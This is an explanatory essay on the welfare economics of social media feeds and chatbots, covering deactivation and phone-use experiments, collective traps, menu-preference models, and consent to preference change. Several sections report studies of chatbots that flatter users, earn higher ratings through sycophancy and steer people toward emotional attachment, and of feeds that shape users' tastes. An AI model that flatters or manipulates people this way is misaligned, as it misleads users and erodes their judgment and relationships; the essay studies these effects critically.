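The choice between Ines's January tastes and her June tastes arises only if something has changed what she wants. In several large experiments, people used social media or chatbots a great deal and seemed to gain little from them. There are at least three possible explanations besides a change of taste, and each calls for a different comparison.

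Suppose Ines spends two hours on an app every evening. She would want 50 euros to give it up for a month, yet she would feel slightly better without it.

| Source of the gap | Why she keeps watching | Comparison that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-control | At night she watches more than she would have chosen that morning | Let her set limits in advance |
| Habit | Earlier viewing makes her want more now | Pay her to cut down, then see what she does when the payments stop |
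| Other people | She would miss out if she left and her friends stayed | Ask what she would want for leaving alone, and what for everyone leaving together |
| Induced taste | The system changed what she wants | Give people different versions at random, then compare what they want |

A habit also affects how Ines ranks her options, so it is part of θ in the broad sense. But she could form a habit with a fixed list of videos that nobody had chosen for her. In the table, "induced taste" means what the system adds through its selection of videos or its way of answering. Even a large gap is not evidence that the system changed her tastes if the gap comes from weak self-control, habit or what her friends do.

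### Leaving Facebook for a month

Economists often estimate the value of a free app from how much people would need to be paid to give it up. The policy brief *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) cites estimates that individual platforms are each worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year to American users.

Leaving Facebook improved users' well-being in one experiment, although it should have made them worse off if such sums measured welfare. For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues had randomly chosen users deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections. They spent less time online and more time watching television alone and seeing family and friends. Their score on an index of well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about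 the 54th. A later experiment, which the brief also reports, found a gain of about 0.05 standard deviations from five more weeks off Facebook or Instagram.

So people put a high price on Facebook even though, on average, it made them feel slightly worse. This counts against treating the price as a measure of how they feel, but it doesn't prove the price was a mistake. People who left Facebook also knew less about the news, and a person could reasonably want payment for that even if she felt better.

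After the month, the people who had left Facebook used it much less and put a lower value on it. Allcott and colleagues conclude that the usual estimates may overstate what Facebook is worth to its users. The lower valuations could mean that people had lost a habit, that they had found a month away better than they expected, or that Facebook's feed had been sustaining a taste that faded without it. The experiment removed the whole platform at once, so it cannot separate these explanations.

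### Self-control and habit

*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) measured each of these with a separate treatment. In 2020 the study recorded the phone use of 1,933 American adults, who averaged 153 minutes a day on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

To measure habit, they offered about a quarter of the participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day. Cutting down also made it easier to keep using less after the payments stopped. This group used the apps for 19 minutes a day less than the others in the first three weeks afterward, and 12 minutes less in the next three.

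Participants predicted this lasting effect quite accurately but hardly acted on it. They knew about the payments three weeks in advance, and someone who accounted for the habit would have started cutting down early, as Becker and Murphy's rational addict does. These participants cut back by only about 5 minutes a day before the payments began, which is 12% of what the researchers' model predicts for people who pay full attention to habit.

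To measure self-control, the researchers gave 60% of the participants a tool for setting daily time limits, and any change to a limit took effect the next day. Use fell by 22 minutes a day over twelve weeks. On average, these participants were willing to pay $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks, which is hard to explain unless they expected to use the apps more than they wanted to.

The model combines the two forces. Let x be a person's use in a period and s the stock of habit that she brings to it:

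sₜ₊₁ = ρ(sₜ + xₜ)

Here ρ is the share of the stock and of current use that carries over to the next period. In advance, she values her use at u(x, s). When the time comes, she chooses as if it were worth

u(x, s) + γx

where γ is the strength of temptation. Temptation increases her use today, and the resulting habit increases her use later. The researchers estimate that without self-control problems, people would use these apps for 48 minutes a day less, a reduction of 31%.

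Habit can more than double the extra use that temptation causes. For a simplified calculation, suppose each minute of regular use eventually makes a person want another 0.54 of a minute. If temptation alone adds 22 minutes, the total increase is 22/(1 − 0.54), or about 48 minutes.

Individuals varied widely around the average. Self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. When asked about their phone use in general, 42% said it was about right. Most thought their phone made their life better, though 19% thought it made their life worse.

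Allcott and colleagues estimate in their brief that these self-control problems cost about $4.62 per person over three weeks. Spread over 48 minutes a day, that is less than 30 cents an hour. The loss is small because much of the extra time is worth only slightly less to people than what they would otherwise have done. People can therefore use a platform more than they want to and still benefit from having it.

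The brief also suggests how to tell an addictive feature from one that is merely engaging, since both increase use. People choosing in advance would want to restrict their future use of the addictive feature but allow themselves more of the engaging one. Ines might schedule an extra half-hour to watch a better boxing series, but she wouldn't do so just because the app had added autoplay.

Both this test and the 31% figure give priority to what people want in advance. If Ines's judgment at midnight deserves as much respect as her judgment at breakfast, as Bernheim thinks it sometimes does, some of the 48 minutes may not be excessive. The estimate has other weaknesses. The researchers recruited participants through Facebook and Instagram adverts, and weighting the sample to resemble the American population makes the estimate larger. They also guided participants through setting their limits,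 and ran the experiment early in the pandemic, before short videos became much more popular.

The effects on well-being were again small. The payments raised the well-being index by 0.09 standard deviations. The limits raised it by 0.04, which could easily be due to chance. People reported better concentration and less distraction, but their happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety and depression didn't change significantly. Everyone kept their usual feeds, so the experiment can't show whether the feeds had changed anyone's tastes.

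### Staying because others stay

A person may use an app without any failure of self-control and still wish it did not exist. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2025), Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues studied this in experiments with American college students. More than 1,000 took part, according to their policy brief, *Product market traps in social media* (2026).

Students who used TikTok wanted an average of $55 to deactivate it for four weeks if everyone else stayed, and Instagram users wanted $47. But TikTok users would have paid an average of $24, and Instagram users $6, to have all participating students on their campus, themselves included, deactivate their accounts for four weeks.

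These answers imply a ranking of three situations. If a month in which nobody on campus uses the app counts as zero, the average user values the others as follows:

| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses the app | $0 | $0 |
| Everyone uses it, including her | −$24 | −$6 |
| Everyone uses it except her | −$79 | −$53 |

She is $55 better off using TikTok than not using it, so she is right to use it. An economist who saw only that choice would add $55 to the estimated benefits of TikTok, even though the student would pay to be rid of it. Her choice shows how she ranks the last two rows, but not where she ranks the first, because no student can choose it by herself.

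Weak self-control can't explain the difference between $55 and −$24. If a student only wanted help resisting TikTok, she could get it by leaving on her own, without being paid. Her habits and tastes are also the same when she answers both questions, so the comparison isolates the effect of what other people do and gives no evidence of a change in taste.

The share of users in this position is less certain. On the payment questions, 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users put a negative value on the app's presence on campus. When the researchers asked directly whether they would prefer a world without the app, 33% of TikTok users and 57% of Instagram users said yes. Some of the discrepancy may arise because the payment questions were about a month without the app on campus, while the direct question was about a world without it.

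Bursztyn and colleagues also asked users why they stayed on an app they would rather see switched off for everyone. Fear of missing out was the main reason for 40% of these users on TikTok and 76% on Instagram. Only 5% of respondents would have preferred a world without Maps, the comparison app, so the students were not just expressing a dislike of apps. These figures may be quite different for older people and children.

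### What people react to and what they ask for

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues tested whether Twitter's algorithm, which ranked tweets by predicted engagement, showed people what they said they wanted. In February 2023 they collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 users: the first ten the algorithm would have shown, and the ten most recent from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked users, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

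Users rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher than the chronological set overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the chronological set's. The algorithm's tweets made readers angrier, sadder and more anxious, but also happier. Twitter's own tests had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the platform. Engagement was therefore a weak guide to what users said they wanted in general, and it was misleading for political tweets.

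The researchers then simulated a feed by selecting the ten tweets that each user rated highest out of roughly twenty. This feed contained less anger. It was also less partisan, mostly because it left out tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards the user's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. A feed that gave people what they asked for might therefore show them fewer opinions they disagree with, and people would differ on whether that improves their welfare. Because the simulation drew on so few tweets, it can't show what a platform could achieve with its whole catalogue.

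The gap between engagement and ratings might reflect impulse, as in Kleinberg and colleagues' model. The researchers measured each timeline at a single point in time, so the gap doesn't show that Twitter changed anyone's tastes. The algorithm also influences the chronological set, since people often follow accounts that it has shown them. Milli and colleagues note that experiments of up to three months on Facebook and Instagram found no significant effect of ranking on how much users disliked the other political side.

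### Wanting more and liking it less

Psychologists distinguish liking an experience from wanting it. The two usually go together, but people with an addiction may want something more and more while enjoying it less. Their choices would then be evidence of what they want but poor evidence of what they enjoy.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues looked for this pattern in people who talked to chatbots (*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, 2025). They adjusted the language model Llama-3.1-70B with a steering vector, which changes a model's internal activity to strengthen or weaken a particular trait. This gave them five versions, ranging from cold and formal to very warm. The warm versions joked, expressed emotions, claimed to have had experiences and tried to build a relationship.

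The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to these versions. Participants had a five- to ten-minute conversation every weekday for four weeks, some about personal matters and others about politics. In a separate trial, another 1,506 people had one conversation and answered further questions a month later.

On scales from 0 to 100, the warm and cold versions differed as follows in the four-week trial:

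| | Warm versions minus cold versions |
|---|---|
| How engaging, first conversation | 11 points |
| How engaging, twentieth conversation | 4 points |
| How helpful, average over the month | 0.2 points (not significant) |
| Sadness when conversations ended | 6.0 points |
| Wish for AI companionship in future | 5.8 points |

About half of the narrowing from 11 points to 4 came from the warm versions becoming less engaging over the month, and the rest came from people growing to like the cold versions more. Sadness at the end of conversations increased for everyone, and somewhat faster with warm versions. Most of the increase came in the last week, when participants were about to lose access. Participants also came to feel less understood by the chatbot over the month.

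Among the studies discussed here, this one gives the best evidence of an induced taste. The researchers asked participants about their wish for AI companionship before and after the month. They also assigned the chatbot versions at random, so differences in self-control or in friends' behaviour should have balanced out. Everyone had the same schedule, so the warm versions can't have created the wish just by keeping people on the app for many more hours.

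The 5.8-point difference is relative to a cold chatbot rather than no chatbot, so some of it may have come from cold versions putting people off AI companionship. Participants also reported a wish rather than choosing between companions. Some may have discovered that they liked this kind of company, since they still found the warm versions slightly more engaging at the end. In the trial with a single conversation, the researchers found no significant difference a month later. This suggests that repetition matters, although they did not randomly assign people between the two trials.

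At the end, participants could choose to say goodbye to the chatbot, which took extra time, and 44% did. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high as in the trial with one conversation. But people with warm versions were not significantly more likely to say goodbye than people with cold ones.

In the month-long trial, 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more but like it less, while 45% came to want it more and like it more. If wanting and liking had each risen or fallen at random, about a quarter of participants would have shown that first pattern, so the 23% is not strong evidence by itself. The comparison between warm and cold versions is more informative. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people who talk to a warm version instead of a cold one, one additional person comes to want the chatbot more but like it less. For warm versions combined with personal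 topics, the estimate is one in 11.

Moderately warm versions produced the most attachment, while the warmest seem to have put some people off. By the researchers' measure, typical models released in 2025 were already a little over halfway from the unadjusted model to the level of warmth that produced the most attachment.

Compared with cold versions, the warm versions had no detectable effect on psychological health. The average effect on emotional health was 0.00 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05), and the effect on social health was 0.04, which could be due to chance. Warm versions improved people's mood immediately after a conversation by about 2.5 points out of 100, but this benefit shrank over the month. People who discussed personal matters ended up with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they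 were no worse off than people who had talked to a chatbot only once, so the difference may reflect a missed benefit more than a harm.

Kirk and colleagues cite other research that reported larger benefits, linking chatbots to better mood, less loneliness and relief from suicidal thoughts. Their own trial tested a general-purpose model on a sample of the general population, so it does not rule out benefits for lonely people or from chatbots designed for therapy.

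### Whether users reward flattery

Carroll and colleagues' suspicion that a chatbot can earn better ratings by flattering people has some experimental support. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated flattering answers about 9% higher in quality than non-flattering ones, both when they read about hypothetical situations and when they talked to a chatbot themselves. The flattering chatbot also made people more certain that they were right in a personal conflict and less willing to repair the relationship.

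Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, found that more flattery doesn't always earn more approval. They compared four versions of one model. One was told to put accuracy first, one to flatter mildly and one to flatter strongly, while the default got no special instructions. When a user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version was right 82% of the time, the default 60% and the strongly flattering version 9%. In one study, 200 people discussed political questions with one of these versions, and in another, 198 people received feedback on emails they had written.

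Users found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the others. But they rated neither flattering version significantly higher than the default, which already tended to agree with them. Approval clearly didn't track accuracy, but the version people used made no significant difference to how often they changed their opinions or to the quality of their final emails, as graded by another AI model. Each study had only about fifty people per version, so it could have missed a modest effect.

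In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 Americans discussed a personal problem with three unlabelled chatbots, one flattering, one neutral and one challenging, and then picked one to continue with. The flattering one was chosen by 54.6%, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who picked it tended to say it understood them best, but they were not significantly more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

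An economist could reasonably infer from this choice that people value feeling understood, but it is riskier to infer that the flattering chatbot is better for them. The same researchers ran a three-week trial with 1,364 people, most of whom discussed personal matters with one of the three chatbots. Those who used the flattering one ended up less satisfied with their contact with other people than those who used the neutral one, scoring 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70. They did not spend less time with others, so data on time spent socializing would not have shown the difference.

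One explanation is that the flattering chatbot changed what people expected from their friends. Friends need time to understand a problem, and sometimes they disagree. Someone who gets used to instant agreement may enjoy the same conversation with a friend less than before, because the chatbot has changed her standards. The fall in satisfaction was associated with feeling almost as well understood by the chatbot as by other people, which fits this explanation.

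But the effect is small, and the researchers had listed satisfaction as an exploratory measure. They also chose topics on which flattery was likely to matter, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship. The trial included a group with no chatbot, but its members did not fill in the weekly surveys, so the baseline for satisfaction is a neutral chatbot. General mood did not differ between the three chatbots.

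### What the well-being scales miss

Most of these findings about welfare come from short questionnaires. In the phone experiment, the well-being index combined responses to seven statements about happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety, depression, concentration, distraction and sleep over the previous three weeks. Kirk and colleagues used standard scales for depression, anxiety, loneliness, social contact and general well-being.

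None of these questions measures whether a person's beliefs are true or whether she treats others well. Leaving Facebook lowered people's knowledge of the news and raised their well-being scores, but the index includes only the gain in well-being. A flattering chatbot that made someone wrongly sure of herself in a quarrel could also leave her score unchanged. Both omissions matter on an objective list theory of welfare. On Kahneman's view, they matter only if her beliefs or her treatment of others eventually affect how she feels, which a study lasting a few weeks might not detect.

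A small average effect can also hide large effects on a few people. Suppose a chatbot raises well-being by 0.1 standard deviations for nine out of ten people and lowers it by 0.9 for the tenth. The average effect is zero. The trials discussed here recruited fairly broad groups of adults, and Kirk and colleagues warn that vulnerable users may suffer harms that do not appear in such a sample.

People may also change how they use a rating scale, as Bernheim suspects colostomy patients do. If a month with a warm chatbot raised someone's standards for good company, she might rate the same friendships lower even if her life had not become worse.

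Another limitation of the deactivation experiments is that they measured how people felt after leaving a platform that nearly everyone else still used. In Bursztyn and colleagues' figures, that is the worst of the three situations. If Facebook users in 2018 also feared missing out, that fear reduced the measured gain of 0.09 standard deviations, and they might have gained more if their friends had left as well.

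## Whether agreeing to influence in advance makes later choices count

A company could answer much of the criticism of its feed by showing that its users had agreed to be influenced. If Ines asked in January for a feed that would teach her to like boxing, she approved of the change given her January tastes and is content with it given her June tastes. Under this proposal, an influenced choice still counts if the person chose that influence. That person, rather than an economist, then decides which of her tastes should count.

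Asking for such a feed is a second-order choice, meaning a choice about which menus or influences to face, or which tastes to have in the future. Economists have mostly studied a simple kind, in which a person picks a menu now and an option from it later.

### Wanting more options and wanting fewer

Someone who knew exactly what she would want later would care only about the best item on each menu. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied people who care about more than that. In his model, a menu is at least as good as any smaller menu it contains, and two menus combined may be strictly better than either alone. A person might have such preferences because she is unsure of her future tastes. The economist Sadowski writes Kreps's formula as

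V(A) = the sum, over all possible tastes s, of μ(s) × (the highest uₛ(x) in A)

Here μ(s) is the probability that she will have tastes s, and uₛ(x) is option x's score under those tastes. Suppose Ines chooses a catalogue in January to use in June, and thinks she is equally likely to have either of two sets of tastes. Under the first, lessons score 5 and fights score 2, and under the second, lessons score 2 and fights score 6. A catalogue of lessons is worth 3.5 to her, a catalogue of fights 4, and a catalogue with both 5.5.

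People also pay to have fewer options. Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, describe a woman who prefers a vegetarian lunch when she thinks about it in the morning, but knows that she will crave a hamburger by noon. She may choose a vegetarian restaurant to avoid the craving. Their main condition, set-betweenness, applies to any two menus A and B:

If menu A is at least as good as menu B, then A is at least as good as the two menus combined, and the combined menu is at least as good as B.

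Together with standard axioms, this condition holds exactly when the value of a menu has the form

U(A) = the highest u(x) + v(x) in A, minus the highest v(y) in A

where u ranks options when she can commit to one in advance, and v measures how tempting each option is. She later chooses the option with the highest u + v. The difference between the highest v on the menu and the v of her choice is what self-control costs her.

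This example uses four versions of Ines, with invented scores. When they can commit, the first three score lessons at 10 and fights at 4. The temptation of fights is 0 for the first, 4 for the second and 8 for the third. The fourth likes fights better than lessons. Lessons don't tempt any of them.

| | Lessons only | Fights only | Both | What she watches if offered both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not tempted | 10 | 4 | 10 | Lessons |
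| Tempted, but resists | 10 | 4 | 6 | Lessons |
| Tempted, and gives in | 10 | 4 | 4 | Fights |
| Prefers fights | 4 | 10 | 10 | Fights |

If the app always offers both, the first two leave identical records, and so do the last two. An economist could tell the two in each pair apart by offering to remove the fights, because willingness to give up points for this would reveal a conflict that can't be seen in the choice of video. The woman who resists would give up 4 points and the woman who gives in would give up 6, while the one who prefers fights would refuse the offer.

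Set-betweenness excludes some plausible cases. If gossip and fights together wore Ines down more than either did alone, a menu of lessons, fights and gossip could be worse than lessons with fights and also worse than lessons with gossip. Gul and Pesendorfer rule this out to stay close to the standard model, so that only the most tempting item matters. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2009), in *Temptation-Driven Preferences*, argue that the condition is too restrictive even for people whose only departure from the standard model is temptation. Set-betweenness also excludes Kreps's case, in which the combined menu is better than either of the menus it combines. Someone who is unsure of her future tastes and uses a feed with thousands of tempting videos could easily have preferences that violate the condition in both ways.

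The two models differ in which of Ines's tastes count. In Kreps's formula, she keeps both options because she accepts in advance whatever she will want in June. When she pays to remove the fights, she rejects in advance something she may want later. Gul and Pesendorfer treat this as the judgment of one person whose preferences never change, so removing an unwanted temptation clearly makes her better off. They note that an older model by Robert Strotz predicts the same behaviour for people who always give in, but attributes it to a conflict between an earlier and a later self. In his model, removing an option can never be a clear gain, because the later self loses something she wants. We can't tell from Ines's payment which description is right.

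### Preferences about preferences

Ines might want to control more than her menus, since she may also care about what she comes to want and how that happens. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, call a preference about another preference a meta-preference. For example, a person with a guilty pleasure likes something but wishes she didn't. They distinguish this from a wish about future preferences, such as one author's wish to like mushrooms, and from a preference about the means of change.

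Their argument targets technical remedies that penalise a recommender for shifting users' preferences away from what they would otherwise have been. Suppose a feed gives Ines and Tomas the same new taste for boxing, and only Ines hoped to acquire it. A rule based only on the size or cause of the shift must treat them alike. To tell the welcome shift from the unwelcome one, the designer needs to know what each of them wanted to become. This is convincing as an argument about respecting people's wishes, but it doesn't show that a welcome shift is good for the person.

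Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender could ask for consent before showing something likely to change a user, much as film ratings warn viewers. They also suggest that it could show a user the preferences it has inferred, such as a liking for 1970s musicals, and let her disagree. Asking for consent requires the company to predict how its recommendations will change people, which few companies can do with much confidence.

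Economists have also asked whether choices alone could show that someone changed her preferences deliberately. Boissonnet, Ghersengorin and Gleyze (2022), in *Revealed Deliberate Preference Change*, describe each option by its attributes and call an attribute relevant if it affects how the person ranks options. They propose two axioms:

- **Restricted Reversals.** Preferences change only because some attribute becomes relevant or irrelevant. An employer who stops caring about gender must disregard it in every later hire.
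- **Acyclicity.** A person does not undo a change unless some attribute that was not part of it has since become relevant or irrelevant.

Suppose Ines ranks videos in January only by whether they teach her something, and in March only by whether they excite her. If in May she goes back to caring only about whether they teach her something, she violates the second axiom, because she could have kept that ranking in March. She satisfies the axiom if she goes back after also starting to care whether anyone gets hurt.

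Boissonnet and colleagues prove that the axioms hold exactly when a person acts as if she had two fixed rankings. One ranks combinations of attributes. The other, her meta-preference, ranks the sets of attributes that might matter to her. At each step she adopts the best set she can reach by revising the attributes she is currently aware of. They give nudges and conformism as examples of change that is not deliberate. A violation of the second axiom may be a sign of such change, but it may also mean that the economist has misjudged which attributes matter.

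Passing is weaker evidence. If a feed moved Ines from teaching to excitement and kept her there, she would never reverse anything, so the second axiom would hold no matter how little she had deliberated.

The feed can also influence a deliberate change by controlling what she notices first. Boissonnet and colleagues illustrate this with two voters who start out identical and adopt whichever concerns make their favourite candidate look best. In scores invented to fit the example, a voter who cares about conviction adds 9 points for Candidate R's strong convictions and 4 for Candidate D's. A voter who cares about honesty adds 3 points for D's honesty and subtracts 4 for R's corruption.

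The first voter attends a debate, starts to care about conviction and favours R, who scores 9. When she later learns of the corruption, she disregards it because her best candidate would score only 7 if she took it into account. The second voter hears about the corruption first and starts to care about honesty. After the debate she cares about both, and favours D by 7 to 5. Both voters change deliberately and learn the same facts, but they support different candidates because they learn those facts in a different order.

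### Four practical forms of agreement

A company could let Ines make second-order choices in several ways:

| | What she decides | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Usage limit | How long she watches | It leaves the selection of videos to the company |
| Choice of ranking algorithm | How the app selects videos | She may not know how each algorithm would change her |
| Written instructions to an assistant | Anything she can put into words | She may not be able to say what she wants |
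| Review after a period away | Whether to go back, and on what terms | Changes in her tastes may outlast the break |

A limit is the closest of these to Gul and Pesendorfer's restricted menu, and most participants in the digital addiction experiment chose to set one. Setting a limit is good evidence that someone expects to watch too much, but little evidence of whether she minds coming to like boxing. Choosing an algorithm is more directly a choice about the influence itself, provided the algorithm's description covers its effects on people. Being told that an algorithm shows "what you'll love" would not help Ines decide whether she wants to develop those tastes.

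Instructions are the most flexible. Ines could write that she wants to learn about boxing but never to enjoy seeing someone hurt, which no choice of menu would express. However, writing down one's preferences turns out to be hard even in simple cases. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, asked 267 American adults to choose between lotteries in 13 pairs, and then to write instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. Participants later made 13 new choices of a similar kind. The researchers gave one copy of Claude Opus 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic, each person's earlier choices, and another copy her instructions. They then counted how many of her new choices each predicted:

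| Information given to the AI agent | New choices predicted |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| Her written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions an AI wrote from her earlier choices | 73% |
| Her 13 earlier choices | 74% |

As few as two well-selected choices predicted as well as the instructions. AI-written instructions did about as well as the full set of choices, so the problem seems to lie mainly in how people describe their preferences rather than in the use of words. Results also varied widely among participants. Choices worked better for 46% and instructions for 28%, and the two tied for the rest.

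### Why better prediction does not settle the matter

Ellis and Huang scored each agent by whether it matched what the person later chose. This standard is sensible for lotteries in a session of about half an hour, when nothing was designed to change what people wanted, but poor when someone writes an instruction in order to stop doing what she usually does. Suppose Ines tells her assistant to show no fights after eleven, but chooses to watch a fight on eight of ten late evenings when she decides for herself. An agent that copies her record matches 80% of those choices, while one that obeys her instruction matches at most 20%. The gap in scores would be the same whether the late fights were the best part of her day or the reason she was exhausted.

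Even the lottery results leave some doubt. Choices had the greatest advantage among people who often violated expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk. For example, someone might prefer a sure prize to an 80% chance of a larger one, but prefer a 20% chance of the larger prize to a 25% chance of the smaller. Some economists regard such patterns as errors, and others regard them as reasonable attitudes to risk. If they are errors, an agent trained on choices predicts better partly because it repeats them. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that a person's true preferences may be unclear when stated and revealed preferences differ, for instance because of a bias towards the present.

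Someone still has to decide which source an assistant should follow when they conflict. When the models had both sources and the two pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the written instructions 67% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did so 49% of the time. Ellis and Huang think differences in training may explain the gap. A user who never considers which source should take priority will probably get whichever priority the developer's training produced.

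### Constructive Alignment

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose to limit how AI systems change people's preferences over time. They accept that influence is unavoidable, and want a system to improve a person's well-being subject to five constraints:

- **Inner coherence.** It should not set her immediate wants against her longer-term goals and values.
- **Reflective endorsement.** She should not reject what happened when she looks back on it.
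- **Bounded influence.** It should not move her preferences too far or too fast from a baseline.
- **Epistemic integrity.** It should not make her factual beliefs less accurate.
- **Empowerment under uncertainty.** The less certain it is of what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

The combination is better than any of these alone. Bob, whom exposure turns into a conspiracy theorist, would endorse the result, because Kanwal and Tran judge endorsement by a person's final preferences. But if the theories are false, the constraint on beliefs would rule out the exposure. Ines's taste for boxing is harder to classify because it needn't involve a false belief. Much then depends on how far the feed may move her, and from which baseline. In the earlier example, a limit of 20 percentage points would permit the feed if the baseline were a chronological feed, but forbid it if the baseline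 were random videos or no app.

Kanwal and Tran leave both the limit and the baseline open. They also leave open how to divide preferences into layers, how to measure conflict and regret, and how to estimate errors of belief, and they describe each of these as an empirical and normative decision. They consider a baseline of no intervention inadequate when a person's existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination. They also call their five constraints meta-preferences, but Ashton and Franklin use that term for preferences that users actually have. Designers would impose the five constraints, none of which requires a person's agreement beforehand.

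### When the agreement has been shaped too

Ashton and Franklin concede that a recommender might change people's meta-preferences and so obtain their consent to everything else. Asking whether Ines consented to that change raises the same question about her consent at the next level, and at every level after that.

Noor (2005), in *Temptation, Welfare and Revealed Preference*, raises a version of this objection to Gul and Pesendorfer. Their model assumes that a person chooses her menu before she feels temptation. But a dieter may be tempted by the restaurant as well as by the burger, and so avoid committing to a salad. Noor points to people with addictions who say they want a treatment that would block the drug's effects but don't keep taking the treatment. If Ines turns down a lock, temptation may be the reason she wants the fights to remain available.

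Noor proposes looking at choices made long before they take effect. People often plan to resist a temptation and then give in when it arrives, as Ines did with her Friday bedtime, so he infers that distant temptations are easier to resist. He defines what a person judges best for herself by what she chooses as the delay between choice and outcome grows. Ines could choose in January what the app may show her in July. This would weaken the pull of tonight's clip, but it would not undo a change in her tastes. If the feed has already made her love boxing, she will still choose boxing for July.

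People's endorsements can also be less reliable than they seem. In Johansson, Hall and colleagues' *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (2013), participants chose which of two faces they found more attractive, and the researchers sometimes used a card trick to swap in the face they had rejected. In research of this kind, people often fail to notice the swap and endorse the option they rejected. Making a choice doesn't necessarily change what people want. *Does choice change preferences?* reports a large experiment with monetary lotteries that found no such effect. But a user who confirms that her feed "reflects who she is" may be endorsing whatever the company has shown her.

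If agreement counted only when nothing had shaped it, the regress would rule out every agreement. To judge a particular feed, it is enough to require that the feed itself did not produce the agreement. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to use the feed or stay off it, then offering both groups the same choice of algorithms. If 70% of those who stayed off refused the watch-time version, but only 40% of those who had used the feed for ten weeks did, the feed would have produced some of the agreement to it.

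### Tastes that nobody can foresee

Ines may agree to a feed without understanding what it will do to her. L. A. Paul's argument about transformative experience suggests that in some cases she couldn't find out beforehand. Keeping her options open requires less of her than approving a particular change. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, build on a reading of Kreps's model in which people want flexibility because they cannot foresee every contingency. But Ines may want both lessons and fights to stay available without wanting the feed to choose between them.

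Researchers can check how well people foresee their tastes. Ahn and Sarver observe that most work on menus gives little attention to a person's later choice from the menu, although that choice reveals more about how uncertain her tastes were. Suppose new users choose catalogues in January as if they were equally likely to prefer lessons or fights in June, but in June nine in ten pick fights. They have misjudged something about themselves or the feed, so their January agreement is weaker evidence.

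People may also misjudge a tool meant to represent them. Ellis and Huang let participants decide whether an AI agent should learn from their choices or their instructions. Among participants for whom one method worked better, 56% picked that method, which was not significantly different from guessing.

The company could help by telling Ines what usually happens. It might report that out of 100 people like her (the figures are invented), 60 came to watch mainly fights, 25 slept less and 15 later wished they had chosen differently. She still wouldn't know what loving boxing would be like, but she would know what she was risking. The company would need to interpret the last figure carefully, since people who have changed may judge the change by their new tastes.

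### Agreement without an exit

Suppose Ines would be 50 euros a month worse off without the app, because her friends would stay on it. The company then changes how it selects videos, and she expects the change to make her 30 euros a month worse off. She accepts the new terms because she is still 20 euros better off than if she left. Her acceptance shows only that she expects the harm to be less than 50 euros. The more she would lose by leaving, the more harm she could expect and still accept. If she could refuse the change and keep using the app with her friends, accepting it would show that she expected no net harm from it.

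She also needs to be able to change her mind later, but a limit she could cancel immediately at midnight would hardly restrain her. A delay like the one in the digital addiction experiment avoids most of this conflict. If cancelling takes effect the next day, she can revoke the arrangement without giving in to the temptation it was meant to control.

The right to withdraw permission does little to protect people from changes that stop them wanting to withdraw it. Once Bob believes the conspiracy theories, he won't ask the system to stop. The company could make permission expire after three months and ask for it again after the user has spent two weeks away from the feed. Two weeks might be enough for Ines to notice that she sleeps better without the app, but probably not for Bob to reconsider his beliefs.

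### What would make an agreement informative

If Ines agrees to a feed that will give her a taste for boxing, she may have judged the change to be good for her. But she may also have agreed because the feed had already influenced her, because she didn't know its likely effects, or because refusing was too costly. Her agreement is better evidence of the favourable judgment if the circumstances exclude the other explanations:

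- She chooses outside the system's influence, ideally before using it.
- She knows the typical results for people like her.
- She can refuse or later revoke the influence without losing everything else the app provides.

Her agreement would still be fallible evidence about her welfare. Derek, who wants above all to be a poet, could meet every condition and still hate the life he chose. Her agreement would also cover only the effects she knew about. If the company told her that she would come to like boxing but not that she would sleep an hour less, it could cite her agreement to defend the new taste but not the lost sleep.
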